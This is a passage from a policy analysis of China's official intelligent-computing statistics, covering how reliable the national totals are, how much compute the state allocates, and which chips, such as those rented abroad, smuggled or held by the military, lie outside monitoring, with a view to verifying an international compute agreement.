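| September 2026 | MIIT | 2,592 | 71 |

The December figure comes from CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and the July figure comes from Gao and Xiang's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026).

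Growth seems to jump each time the series switches from MIIT to the data administration. If capacity had grown steadily between June and September 2026, it would have been about 2,320 EFLOPS at the end of July. The data administration's figure is 6 percent higher, a difference of about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Companies may have opened several huge sites that month, or the two agencies may count different facilities. MIIT's register covers only facilities with at least 100 standard racks, while Shanghai's notice for the 2025 joint survey mentions no minimum size.

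MIIT and the data administration reported matching totals in March 2026. MIIT's vice minister gave a total of 1,882 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). A week later, the figure given at the data administration's event in Fuzhou was 1.88 million PFLOPS, CGTN reported. The match is reassuring only if each agency did its own count, and one may have used the other's number.

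The rise in late 2025, about 540,000 H100-equivalents in three months, is the hardest to explain by construction alone. Some of it was probably older capacity that officials had only just found or connected.

### Do the safeguards work?

China has three main safeguards against bad data: companies are liable for what they report, officials check the data, and reporting is increasingly automated. Liability should discourage crude lies, although Shanghai's survey notice specifies no fine. Automation prevents typing errors and keeps figures up to date, but if someone set up a system with the wrong precision, it would repeat that mistake every day.

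MIIT's official reasons for automating, such as scattered resources and slow monitoring, suggest that it was more worried about missing information than about fraud. But its January 2026 order also called for stronger checks on data quality, according to 环球网, so it was probably not satisfied with the data.

The evidence that these measures work is thin. CAICT, which gave the assurance that officials can now establish the national total, helps run the platform. Xinhua reported the number of monitoring records but not how often they were wrong. Automated monitoring through the data administration's platform also covered only 59 percent of national capacity in July 2026, according to the administration's own figures.

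Site visits would provide better evidence. If inspectors visited 200 randomly chosen data centers and found errors of more than 10 percent at 30 of them, foreign governments would have a rough idea of how far to trust the figures from the rest. MIIT's energy inspections are the closest existing equivalent. If their results were published, they would show how honestly operators report their electricity use, but not how honestly they report their chips.

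### What electricity use can reveal

Electricity use provides a check on the national total that doesn't rely on chip reports. 中国电子报 put the electricity use of China's computing facilities in 2025 at 170 billion kilowatt-hours, which works out to an average of 19.4 gigawatts.

The 1.9 million H100-equivalents reported for March 2026 would draw about 2.5 gigawatts at full power, assuming 1.3 kilowatts each. Cooling and other losses would bring the total to about 3.3 gigawatts if all sites were as efficient as China's largest ones. The assumed 1.3 kilowatts is similar to the 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent implied by Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

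The dates do not match, however, because the electricity figure covers all of 2025 and capacity grew quickly that year. The June 2025 total of 788 EFLOPS is a fairer comparison. On the same assumptions, that capacity would need about 1.4 gigawatts, or 7 percent of the electricity that computing facilities used.

Many chips in China are less energy-efficient than the H100. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which ChinaTalk counts as 224,000 H100-equivalents. It takes almost seven H20s to match the rated performance of one H100, and those seven use several times as much power. If the whole national stock needed twice as much electricity per H100-equivalent, the estimate for June 2025 would rise to 2.8 gigawatts, still only 14 percent of the total.

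General-purpose servers, storage and networks use most of the rest, and nobody knows their share precisely enough to work out the AI share by subtraction. Even if AI chips and their cooling had used all 19.4 gigawatts, that would have powered only about 11 million H100s, or 11,000 EFLOPS. The check can rule out an official total that high, which is almost six times the March figure, but a total twice the true figure could easily pass.

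The electricity figure may itself be wrong. Estimates of how much electricity the world's data centers used in 2020 range from 196 to 1,200 billion kilowatt-hours, according to HEP Journals' *Inconsistent Data Center Energy Estimates Spur New Statistical Governance Framework* (2026).

Electricity use is a better check on the number of racks. The 10.85 million standard racks in operation in June 2025 could supply about 27 gigawatts to equipment. If 71 percent of them were in use, as in 2026, their equipment could draw up to 19 gigawatts. The electricity figure, minus cooling, is about 14.5 gigawatts. This is three-quarters of the 19-gigawatt maximum, which is plausible because servers rarely run at full power.

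### How the official total compares with outside estimates

ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria added up chips using company reports, research on smuggling and press coverage. Zakaria considers each range 90 percent likely to be right, except the range for chips rented abroad, which has no stated confidence level.

| Source of chips | Millions of H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
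| Smuggled | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| **Total in China** | **1.82** | |
| Rented in other countries | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| **Total available to China** | **2.8** | **1.8–4.8** |

The official figure for March 2026 was 1.90 million H100 equivalents, compared with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. Most of the difference comes from chips in other countries, which China's registers of domestic data centers would not include. ChinaTalk uses 8-bit ratings and the Chinese government uses 16-bit ones, but this makes little difference. Most chips, including the H100, are about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so their speed relative to an H100 stays roughly the same.

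Epoch AI estimates that more chips were smuggled, about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It puts this at roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million, compared with the official total of 1.6 million for that date. The two totals are not far apart, given the uncertainty about smuggling.

Smuggled chips make the close match with ChinaTalk's count harder to interpret. If their owners had hidden all of them from the government, the official total should have been near 1.36 million, but it was 40 percent higher. The official total may include many smuggled chips. ChinaTalk may also have missed some Chinese chips, since it leaves out the smallest manufacturers and counts several others only up to mid-2025. Or local governments may have overstated their capacity enough to make up for the hidden chips. The totals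 alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Nick Corvino's second estimate for ChinaTalk, based on demand, also came to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but it adds little confidence. He calculated that China's AI services and training needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20 percent of all chips were working at any moment. Assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and 30 percent would give 1.9 million.

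In early 2025, the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for that year, according to Gu (2025), well below the 1,590 that officials later reported. So early in the year, they may have underestimated the boom. Their 2024 figure of 725 EFLOPS is more useful. It is eight times the 90 EFLOPS that officials reported for the end of that year, which supports the view that the old official series used a different precision.

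None of these estimates can be used to check the newest official figures. Between March and September 2026, the reported total rose by about 720,000 H100-equivalents, four-fifths of what ChinaTalk thought Chinese chipmakers had ever produced. Production may have grown that fast, or imports may have increased. Treaty partners would need a new chip count to verify the rise, especially if an agreement froze each country's compute at its declared level. If China's declared total included chips that did not exist, China could install real ones later without appearing to exceed the limit.

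## How much Chinese compute does the state allocate?

At the end of 2025, the data administration's platform could schedule only about 7 percent of China's intelligent computing capacity. Owners and their customers decide how to use most of the rest. Chinese officials still often describe the network as one system. *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) describes a plan, presented by officials and engineers at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, to join the country's computing resources into a single grid and treat them as a public utility. If the government decided which jobs ran on which chips, its dispatch records would come close to a declaration of workloads.

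### Six levers

The state has much more influence over how compute gets built than over how people use it. The table separates the main levers.

| Lever | What officials decide | What they leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Which regions get priority for large data centers | Whether anyone builds there |
| Power | Which large projects may go ahead, and who gets cheap electricity | What the machines compute |
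| Funding | Which projects get public money | Most investment by technology companies |
| Ownership | The strategy of state carriers and local government centers | Which customers rent the machines |
| Scheduling | The rules and the platforms | Which machines and jobs go on the platforms |
| User subsidies | Who gets a discount | What the user rents, and often from whom |

The state controls where data centers are built less tightly than the map of hubs suggests. Shaanxi province, which is not a hub, built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. In 2025, however, the NDRC was reviewing new projects more thoroughly and had banned small computing facilities funded by local authorities, according to Reuters reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to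 sell surplus data center compute power*. More than 100 projects had fallen through in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

Electricity prices can influence which chips a company buys. The Strategist reports that in November 2025 China began offering subsidies of up to 50 percent on electricity for data centers that use domestic chips.

Public money pays for a fairly small part of the buildout. The state spent $3.4 billion on data centers in 2024, according to procurement records that Reuters reviewed. Tencent alone made capital investments of 76.7 billion yuan (about $11 billion) that year, mainly in computing infrastructure, and in early 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $54 billion) over three years, according to CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025). Local funds can matter more in smaller cities. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, has paid out over half of its 2 billion yuan fund,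 mainly for power and computing infrastructure, according to Zhang Lulu and Xu Wuxin (2026).

The state also owns a good deal of compute through its three telecom carriers. China Mobile's center in Harbin has a capacity of 6.93 EFLOPS, or about 7,000 H100-equivalents, and CAICT calls it the largest single cluster of any telecom carrier in the world. Beijing could order a carrier to reserve machines for a particular project, but the carriers normally rent them to customers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance run large private fleets.

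For the biggest companies, the supply of chips may matter more than any of these levers. *算力网建设序幕拉开* (中国证券报, 2026) reports that Tencent's president told investors the company's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025 and missed its target because it could not buy enough AI chips. American export controls and Chinese import limits both affect that supply.

### Monitored and schedulable capacity

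The National Data Administration's report on 2025 gives the clearest comparison between what officials can see and what they can direct. Its test platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities and could schedule 110,000 PFLOPS, according to CCPIT. National intelligent computing capacity at the end of that year was 1.59 million PFLOPS, so the schedulable share was:

110,000 / 1,590,000 ≈ 6.9 percent

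That is about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The report does not give the capacity of the 1,129 facilities. By March 2026 the platform was monitoring 1.37 million PFLOPS, more than 12 times the capacity that was schedulable three months earlier.

Monitoring is much easier to arrange than accepting outside jobs, because an operator only has to send readings. To accept outside jobs, the operator has to set machines aside, agree on a price, move the customer's data and run software that may have been written for different chips. Programs for Nvidia chips, for example, do not run unchanged on Huawei's. Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud business, told 中国证券报 that clusters with mixed chips are especially hard to schedule together, and that a long distance between the data and the machines wastes resources.

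The 110,000 PFLOPS is also a ceiling, because it includes all the capacity that could take jobs from the platform, whether or not the platform filled it. The listed purposes are to support the economy, major scientific research and government services. Officials probably have the most say over who gets the machines for research and government services.

Other platforms can also schedule capacity. Shanghai's platform had listed more than 18,000 PFLOPS by July 2025, when the city had about 100,000 PFLOPS of intelligent computing, according to CAICT. The listings included machines in Xinjiang and Hunan, so less than 18 percent of Shanghai's own compute was listed. The platform in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, had gathered 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centers but served only 17 companies, with total sales of 24 million yuan (about $3.4 million).

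The national supercomputing internet, a separate network with its main node in Zhengzhou, links more than 30 centers that together hold 200,000 AI cards, according to 环球网's *从“建算力”到“织算网”我国算力建设将转向新阶段* (2026). If each card provides 300 TFLOPS, the cards would provide 60 EFLOPS in total, about 3 percent of national capacity in March 2026.

Adding these figures would count some machines twice, since a center can join several platforms. Even if all the platforms together could schedule three times as much compute as the data administration's platform, four-fifths of national capacity would remain outside them. Most of the platforms also work as marketplaces, where customers choose from what suppliers offer. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reported that MIIT's platform had about 1,000 registered companies in July 2025, and it had more than 10,000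 in September 2026. That growth is strong evidence of interest in buying compute, but it is little evidence of how much the state allocates.

### Market forces or a single dispatcher?

On June 18, 2026, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play a decisive role in developing the network, while the commission would coordinate agencies and provide policy guidance (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*). The commission also called for "market-based scheduling" (市场化调度), China Securities Journal (中国证券报) reported. MIIT's interconnection plan uses a similar phrase, "market-led, government-promoted".

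The Communist Party has applied the phrase about the market's decisive role to the whole economy since 2013, so its use here is only modest evidence about compute. But it is consistent with the fact that the central platform can schedule only a small share of capacity. It is also compatible with the plan for a public utility, because a utility can be open to everyone and still charge market prices.

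The government still has not decided whether China needs a single scheduling authority. Fang Lei, chairman of the cloud company DataCanvas, told 中国证券报 that the users of computing power should do the scheduling, because they care most about its cost. A model developer could buy capacity from two cloud companies and combine it over fast lines. According to Fang, the price of a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing fell in two years from over a million yuan a year to between 200,000 and 300,000.

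Fang sells computing power and would probably lose influence to a national dispatcher. But the argument has some merit, because a central scheduler would need to know how urgent each job was, where its data was stored and what its owner would pay. The case for central scheduling is stronger during a shortage, when officials may want to reserve scarce chips for the uses they consider best.

A treaty partner would find a single dispatcher's records easier to use. Under Fang's approach, the customer would hold the record of a job split between two clouds, and each cloud company would see only its own half.

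### How a compute voucher works

Compute vouchers let a city decide who gets cheaper computing without assigning any machines. Local governments introduced them in 2023, according to The Strategist. Suppose a company in Xiamen wants to rent computing power worth 2 million yuan. Under a typical scheme, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The city sets an annual budget and decides which users and services qualify.
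2. The company signs a contract with a provider.
3. It runs its jobs and receives a bill.
4. It applies for the subsidy, with the contract and the bill as evidence.
5. Officials check the claim and pay part of the bill. In Xiamen the limit is half, so the company could get back up to 1 million yuan.

A city can also issue the voucher in advance. The provider then deducts it from the bill and claims the money from the city.

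Xiamen and Hohhot each budget 50 million yuan a year for vouchers, and Hohhot sets aside another 20 million for "model vouchers", according to Lian. Chengdu supports research institutions, developers of large models, and highly qualified specialists. Pinghu, a small city near Shanghai, splits the discount among the government, the data center and the service provider, CAICT reports. The voucher budgets are upper limits, and actual spending may be lower.

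The amount of compute involved is small. DataCanvas charges 18 yuan for one hour of computing at 312 TFLOPS, the 16-bit rating of an Nvidia A100. If Hohhot spent its whole budget and paid half of each bill, vouchers would support rentals worth 100 million yuan:

100 million / 18 ≈ 5.6 million hours at 312 TFLOPS

5.6 million × 0.312 PFLOPS / 8,760 hours ≈ 200 PFLOPS, running all year

Hohhot has about 120,000 PFLOPS of intelligent computing, so vouchers would cover less than 0.2 percent of it. The share could be higher, because large customers pay less than DataCanvas's list price and a city may cover a smaller part of the bill. But even if the price were a quarter as high and vouchers paid only a tenth of each bill, the share would be just over 3 percent.

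Records for that small share are fairly good. A claim with a contract and a bill identifies the user, the provider, the amount and usually the purpose. Jiangxi pays its vouchers through the provincial scheduling platform, so officials could compare a claim with the platform's records. An inspector could then ask the user and the provider separately about the same job, though they might have colluded.

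Voucher records would leave out the users who matter most to an agreement, because a company that trains a frontier model on its own chips has no rental bill to claim for. DataCanvas's customers, by contrast, include students who spend a few hundred yuan to learn how models work. A complete set of voucher claims would mostly cover startups, laboratories and small factories.

Local voucher policies can also work against national policy. The Strategist finds that vouchers have more favorable terms in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu than in poorer places such as Kunming, in the southwest. This gives customers a reason to stay in rich cities while the central government is trying to move their computing work elsewhere. In August 2026 Shanghai was still promoting vouchers for computing, models and training text, according to 第一财经.

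### Empty racks and idle chips

Local governments built data centers faster than they found customers. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, by Irene and Nick, cites a Science and Technology Daily report that China had nearly 150 AI data center projects in operation by late 2024 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. President Xi Jinping asked at a high-level party meeting whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk plausibly attributes the rush to local officials' incentives, since a new building counts toward an official's economic record immediately, even if no one is using it yet.

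Reports of idle capacity give very different rates, partly because they measure different things.

| Date | Where | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| About late 2024 | One center in a western city | Below 50% | Racks filled |
| About late 2024 | Servers in the same center | Below 30% | Actual use of installed servers |
| 2025 | Many underused data centers | 20–30% | Load compared with capacity |
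| June 2026 | Average AI data center | Below 60% | "Utilization", not defined |
| June 2026 | Most customers, for one application | Rarely above 20% | Use of the customer's AI chips |
| By May 2026 | National supercomputing internet | From below 50% to full | Use of pooled machines, not defined |
| October 2026 | Weiqiao Guoke center | Nearly 100% | Use of computing power, not defined |

The western center's figures come from Science and Technology Daily, and the 2025 range comes from Reuters. Xia Lixue, who runs the AI infrastructure company Infinigence, gave 中国证券报 the national average, and Fang supplied the figure for customers. Both sell services that promise to reduce idle time, so they have a reason to emphasize it. The Weiqiao Guoke figure comes from the center's director, who would prefer a high number, in 经济日报's *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (2026).

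The same center can have both high and low utilization rates, because rented chips may sit idle and busy chips run well below their rated speed. CAICT considers 40 to 50 percent of rated speed a good result for a training cluster.

Idle capacity complicates a declaration because partners would want proof that the idle chips were not running undeclared jobs. A country that had built too many data centers would therefore have to prove that more chip-hours went unused than a country whose centers were full.

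### The dispute over East Data West Computing

If Beijing can't decide the location of data centers, it is unlikely to have much control over how they are used. Irene and Nick, writing for ChinaTalk, argue that East Data West Computing has shifted data centers west much less than its name suggests. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu are the top three provinces in a ranking based on CAICT's 2025 data. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are fourth and fifth, and most of the rest of the top ten is in the east. As in other countries, much of the new capacity has gone to cheaper land outside major cities, in this case Beijing, Shanghai and the southern coastal cities.

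They also dispute the economic case. The NDRC justified the project by saying that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. But operating costs exclude construction and chips, which cost far more. A ChinaTalk colleague estimates that electricity makes up only about 5 percent of the total cost of a 400-megawatt AI data center over three years. Skilled staff are also scarce in the west. A 2021 industry report found that 87.5 percent of data center workers were in the north, east and south of the country.

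A reader replied on ChinaTalk that "west" in Chinese economic policy often means less developed regions, wherever they are. On this view, the goal is to move work that can tolerate delays away from crowded cities to places with cheaper land and energy, so a data center in Zhangjiakou, northwest of Beijing, would count as a success. This reading is fair, because the policy's official hubs always included the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. It also makes success harder to measure, because companies might have moved to the outskirts without any policy. Another reader suspects that they moved for their own reasons and credited the government afterward.

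Recent local figures suggest that "fake" is too strong a word. Hohhot and Qingyang, both far from the coast, together reported about 230 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by the end of 2025, or one-seventh of the national total. Gansu, Qingyang's province, is not in the CAICT top ten, perhaps because CAICT's data predate most of the city's growth. The two cities may also have used a different numerical precision or overstated their capacity. If the figures are roughly right, the state helped create two large computing centers in places that companies would probably not have chosen on their own, though the figures don't show how much of that capacity is used.

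### Has shortage replaced idleness?

In May 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV described China's computing supply as generally tight, with high costs and a mismatch between regions, in a report carried by 环球网. Daily token use had passed 140 trillion in March, more than 1,000 times the level two years earlier. Tang said Tencent never had quite enough compute and doubted that any chip company could meet demand.

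Computing power can be scarce and idle at the same time because it is not interchangeable. A developer that needs 10,000 linked chips can't use a hundred half-empty data centers with slow connections between them. Xia counts more than ten types of chips with incompatible software in Chinese data centers. Customers also waste capacity by renting whole machines for occasional work, which Fang compares to hiring a car for a month and driving it for two or three days.

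The shortage may shrink the share of compute that platforms can schedule, because an operator whose machines are all rented has nothing to list. In 2025, when MIIT was working with the three carriers on a way to sell spare capacity, many centers were half empty. However, a severe shortage would give officials a stronger reason to ration chips, and they would then need better records of who was using them.

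### What allocation would add to a declaration

The state's allocation of compute would help a declaration much less than its registration would. A registry can list a chip no matter who decides what runs on it, so it could support an exchange of information or a limit on chips. Dispatch records cover only jobs that go through a platform. If 7 percent of a data center's chip-hours went through a platform, the operator would still have to explain the other 93 percent, even if the platform recorded every job perfectly. A limit on training would require records of nearly all chip-hours.

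The other levers leave records that could help partners look for sites missing from the national declaration. A large data center may appear in records of energy reviews, public tenders, loans or subsidy claims, often held by different agencies. If a city subsidized an undeclared center, partners could ask why. Some of these records are accessible from abroad, as Reuters showed when it used procurement data to estimate state spending.

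These records would be most complete for data centers that depend on public money. A private company building for its own use may need only permits and a power connection, and a secret state project could avoid public tenders. Partners could use funding and power records to add sites to a list, but not to rule out sites that lack them.

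## Which Chinese compute lies outside the network?

About two-fifths of China's intelligent computing capacity was outside the data administration's platform at the end of July 2026, though the national total includes it. Other compute may be missing from every Chinese total, such as chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or that the armed forces keep for themselves.

### The official gap

In spring 2026 the platform monitored 1.37 million PFLOPS, which People's Daily put at about 72 percent of national capacity. Gao and Xiang give the same two measures for the end of July, and the table compares the two dates.

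| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National total, EFLOPS | 1,882 | 2,450 |
| Monitored by the platform, EFLOPS | 1,370 | 1,450 |
| Share monitored | about 72% | 59% |
| Not monitored, EFLOPS | 512 | 1,000 |
| Not monitored, H100-equivalents | about 520,000 | about 1.01 million |

The gap nearly doubled in four months because companies opened data centers faster than the platform connected them. National capacity grew by 568 EFLOPS, while monitored capacity grew by 80, or 14 percent as much. The hub city of Qingyang alone expects to add about 90 EFLOPS during 2026, with 22 new data center buildings planned.

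On August 1, Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) still gave the connected share as about 70 percent. That figure is probably from the spring, since 70 percent of the July total would be 1,715 EFLOPS.

The Chinese government knows something about the unmonitored capacity, because the national total includes it. Officials presumably learned of it through surveys or MIIT's register. They could declare these sites, but the data administration would have no automatic readings from them.

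Most of the gap is in places that the state chose for data centers. At the end of July, the eight hubs and three zones for coordinating computing with electricity supply held over 85 percent of national capacity, or at least 2,080 EFLOPS. Even if every monitored machine was in one of those places, more than 630 EFLOPS of that capacity went unmonitored. One likely reason is that the platform covers the ten clusters and some regions outside the hubs. A data center in central Beijing is in a hub but not a cluster, so it may not be connected to the platform.

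### How can MIIT claim national coverage?

In September 2026, six weeks after the July figures, MIIT announced integrated monitoring of compute across the country. The two agencies' statements can both be true because they concern different platforms and measure coverage differently. The data administration counts capacity, while MIIT bases its claim on 31 provincial platforms being connected to its national one.

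If only 60 of a province's 100 data centers send readings to the provincial platform, MIIT can still describe the province as covered once that platform connects to the national one. MIIT gave no figure for the share of capacity that reports automatically, so its claim does not show that the gap has closed. Its platform might cover either more or less than the data administration's.

### What "public" leaves out

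MIIT's 2025 interconnection plan applies to "public compute" (公共算力). MIIT does not define the term in the plan or in its published explanation in 中国电子报. The Chinese word can mean publicly owned or open to the public. MIIT probably means the latter, since one of its targets is to link the public compute of China's leading computing companies, several of which are private. The explanation also describes resources that users can look up and call on as easily as water or electricity.

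Under the construction plan for the platforms, these resources enter the system through companies that supply computing power. A company that supplies no computing power to others has no obvious way to join.

Suppose a cloud company has 20,000 AI cards in one building. It rents out 12,000 and uses 8,000 to develop its own models, so only the 12,000 count as public compute. The next month it takes back 5,000 cards to train a new model. The public total falls to 7,000, although nobody has moved a card. A treaty partner who relied on records of public compute would lose track of those 5,000 cards just as the training began. An agreement would therefore have to cover all the cards in a building, whoever uses them.

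The public part can still matter for frontier AI. MIIT wants companies to schedule jobs across 10,000 cards and to train models with trillions of parameters on mixed clusters of up to 100,000 cards. A developer that trained its model on rented machines like these would leave contracts, bills and scheduling records, though the companies with the most chips have less need to rent than others do.

### Must key companies report their own clusters?

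MIIT's January 2026 order on automated monitoring is broader on paper. According to 环球网's summary, the duty on "key computing companies" applies to their computing resources in general, not only their public compute.

Key companies therefore have to report something, but no public source confirms that this includes clusters for their own use. It may, since MIIT wants companies to use the results to adjust how they deploy their own compute. The 2025 national survey was similarly broad. In Shanghai, it covered the city's AI computing facilities, with no exception for those that a company kept for itself.

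But much of the order is about matching supply with demand, and the phrase "computing company" (算力企业) suggests a business that sells computing power. Alibaba and Tencent would fit that description because they run large clouds. An AI developer that only buys chips for its own models might not. MIIT could settle the question by publishing the list of key companies and the form they fill in.

### Six kinds of compute that may be missing

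The table gives rough sizes for categories of compute that may be missing from the data administration's platform, official totals or both. The categories overlap (a technology company may hold smuggled chips at a small site), so adding them would count some chips twice.

| Category | Size in H100-equivalents | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies' own fleets | Probably hundreds of thousands | Owners, landlords, energy inspectors, perhaps MIIT |
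| AI developers' own clusters | Often thousands each, total unknown | The same |
| Rented or owned abroad | About 1.03 million rented | Host states, cloud companies, chip sellers |
| Imported against US rules | About 450,000 to 660,000 | Owners, landlords, some local officials |
| Military and classified | No reliable public estimate | The armed forces and security agencies |
| Sites below 100 standard racks | Unknown, probably a small share | Local planning offices and power companies |

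### Technology companies' own fleets

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent do not publish the number of chips that they keep for their own use, but their spending gives a rough idea. Tencent's capital spending reached 31.94 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, according to 中国证券报. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues values 16 H100-equivalents at about $500,000, or roughly 220,000 yuan each. If half of Tencent's spending went on AI servers at that price, it bought:

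0.5 × 31.94 billion / 220,000 ≈ 73,000 H100-equivalents

These purchases by one company in one quarter equal about 14 percent of the official gap in March. The true number could be much lower, because chips may cost more in China and part of Tencent's spending goes to buildings and networks. Some of the new servers will also serve cloud customers.

Power contracts are another clue to how much compute companies have. In March 2026 a Chinese data center company won an order to supply ByteDance with about 500 megawatts of future capacity for its Doubao models and other AI work. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, that could run about 385,000 H100s, or half as many H100-equivalents if the chips were half as efficient, though some of the capacity may go to ordinary servers. A company's own fleet can also be in someone else's building, as this order shows, so a partner would need records from both the landlord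 and the tenant.

Chinese officials have other ways to learn about such sites. The Shanghai regulator's 2026 energy inspection list includes Tencent's AI computing center for the Yangtze River Delta, under the name of a different company, 上海珑睿信息科技. A foreign partner could find large sites through such lists, satellite images of cooling equipment and power lines, and the companies' financial reports. None of these sources would show how many of the chips are used for customers and how many for the owner.

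### AI developers' own clusters

A developer's cluster can be important even if it is small by national standards. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to the company's December 2024 technical report. The H800 is about as fast as the H100 at 16-bit precision, so the cluster had a capacity of about 2 EFLOPS, or one-thousandth of the national total in March 2026.

More recent models need bigger clusters. CAICT wrote in 2025 that training a large base model from scratch requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end cards. Such a cluster would provide 3 EFLOPS at 300 TFLOPS per card. The capacity that the data administration did not monitor in July could hold more than 300 clusters of this size.

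Neither size would be easy to hide from the Chinese government. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the DeepSeek cluster would fill more than 1,000 standard racks, which is ten times the registration threshold. It would also exceed the 800 racks at which Shanghai checks a facility against energy limits, whether or not the facility has outside customers.

A finished model may be a foreign partner's best clue to compute outside the network. Developers often publish a model's size and the amount of training data, from which the partner can estimate how many operations the training took. If China's declaration contained no job that large, the partner could ask where the developer had trained the model. This would not work for a model that nobody released or described.

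### Compute abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent 1.03 million H100-equivalents in other countries, about as much as all the domestic capacity missing from the data administration's platform in July. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies own abroad.

China's domestic system is not designed to count Chinese companies' compute abroad. The 2025 survey covered facilities built in each place, and MIIT collects data through Chinese provinces and companies. MIIT could ask a key company about its foreign data centers, but the published targets do not mention them.

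A case in Malaysia shows how hard it can be to decide who should declare such compute. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, or roughly 2,400 chips if each server had eight. The engineers planned to train the model there and take it home. According to the Journal, the employer had first used a subsidiary in Singapore and then registered a company in Malaysia.

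The state responsible for declaring this compute would depend on the treaty's rule:

- **Location:** Malaysia would declare the chips because they are in its territory.
- **Ownership:** Malaysia would probably declare them again, because the Chinese company was only renting.
- **Use:** China would have to declare the training job if the treaty looked past the local company to its Chinese parent. If it did not, the job would count as Malaysian.

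If the Chinese company had bought the servers, the ownership rule could attribute them to China, Singapore or Malaysia, depending on which company was named on the invoice.

The most practical rule would require the host state to declare the site and the chips. Malaysia can inspect the building, check its electricity use and order the operator to produce bills, while China would need permission to do so there. But if the agreement limits training, the developer's home state should also declare the training job, because that state can question the parent company and may have the finished model within its borders. Partners could then match Malaysia's record of 2,400 chips with China's record of the job that ran on them.

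Having host countries declare the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would fail if a host had not joined the agreement. China could then declare all its domestic compute truthfully while its companies trained banned models in that country. If the agreement also limited each country's chips, Chinese developers could rent chips in Malaysia and use up its allowance after China had reached its own. Counting rented chips toward the user's country would prevent that, but the totals would change whenever a contract ended.

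American companies and officials may know more about these chips than Beijing does. Most of the chips are Nvidia's, and the company can compare its sales with what it finds on site. A count of this kind left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Customs records from host countries, cloud companies' bills and checks on chip locations could help find the rest.

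### Chips imported against US rules

Chinese records may include chips that ChinaTalk and Epoch AI count as smuggled. The official total in March was high enough to include many of them, although some owners have reasons to keep them off official lists.

A local platform could record smuggled chips without identifying them as smuggled. Xiamen's reporting format has a field for each customer's Nvidia capacity but none for how the chips entered the country. Chinese officials may not care, since selling the chips is legal inside China.

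A declaration to the United States would be different, because the chip models listed could reveal export control violations. If China listed 5,000 cards of a type that Washington had never allowed it to buy, American investigators would know that someone had broken the law. China might therefore declare more of its compute if it gave only the total capacity of each site, although partners would find that harder to check. The United States could also promise not to use declarations in export control cases, but that promise would be politically difficult to keep if the chips had been stolen or the sellers were American.

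Inspectors could look for undeclared chips of this kind by comparing the serial numbers in a data center with the manufacturer's sales records. Investigators could also look for exports that appear in one country's customs records but not in the next country's. Neither method would reliably find a few hundred cards in a private building.

### Military and classified systems

There is no reliable public estimate of how much compute China's armed forces and security agencies hold. MIIT and the data administration may know little about it either. MIIT's survey and registration notices go to companies, and a military laboratory would have no reason to join a platform that sells spare computing power.

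Procurement records give a partial view of the compute outside the network. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips through public tenders. The quantities were too small to supply a large AI program, but a secret program would probably not have bought its chips through public tenders.

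A count of all the chips in China could set an upper limit on hidden stocks. ChinaTalk's total of 1.82 million H100-equivalents should include military chips, because it is based on imports, smuggling and production rather than on who owns the chips. The official total was slightly higher, at 1.90 million, but the uncertainty is too great to conclude that little was left over for secret systems. If imports, smuggling and production were all at the top of ChinaTalk's ranges, China would have had about 3 million, leaving room for 1.1 million outside the official total.

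The armed forces could also rent machines from a telecom carrier or a cloud company. The chips would then appear in civilian records, possibly under a contractor's name, and partners could count them without learning what they were used for.

An information exchange could leave out military sites if the partners knew this, but a limit on chips or training would have to cover them, because a state could otherwise move a banned project to an army base. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would need some access to suspect military sites, which they would first have to find through satellite images, intelligence or unexplained gaps in the chip supply.

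### Small sites

A site just below the 100-rack registration threshold can hold about 200 H100s, or 0.2 EFLOPS. A thousand such sites would provide about 200 EFLOPS, or 8 percent of the July total. It is unclear how many such sites exist, and most sites that small probably contain few AI chips.

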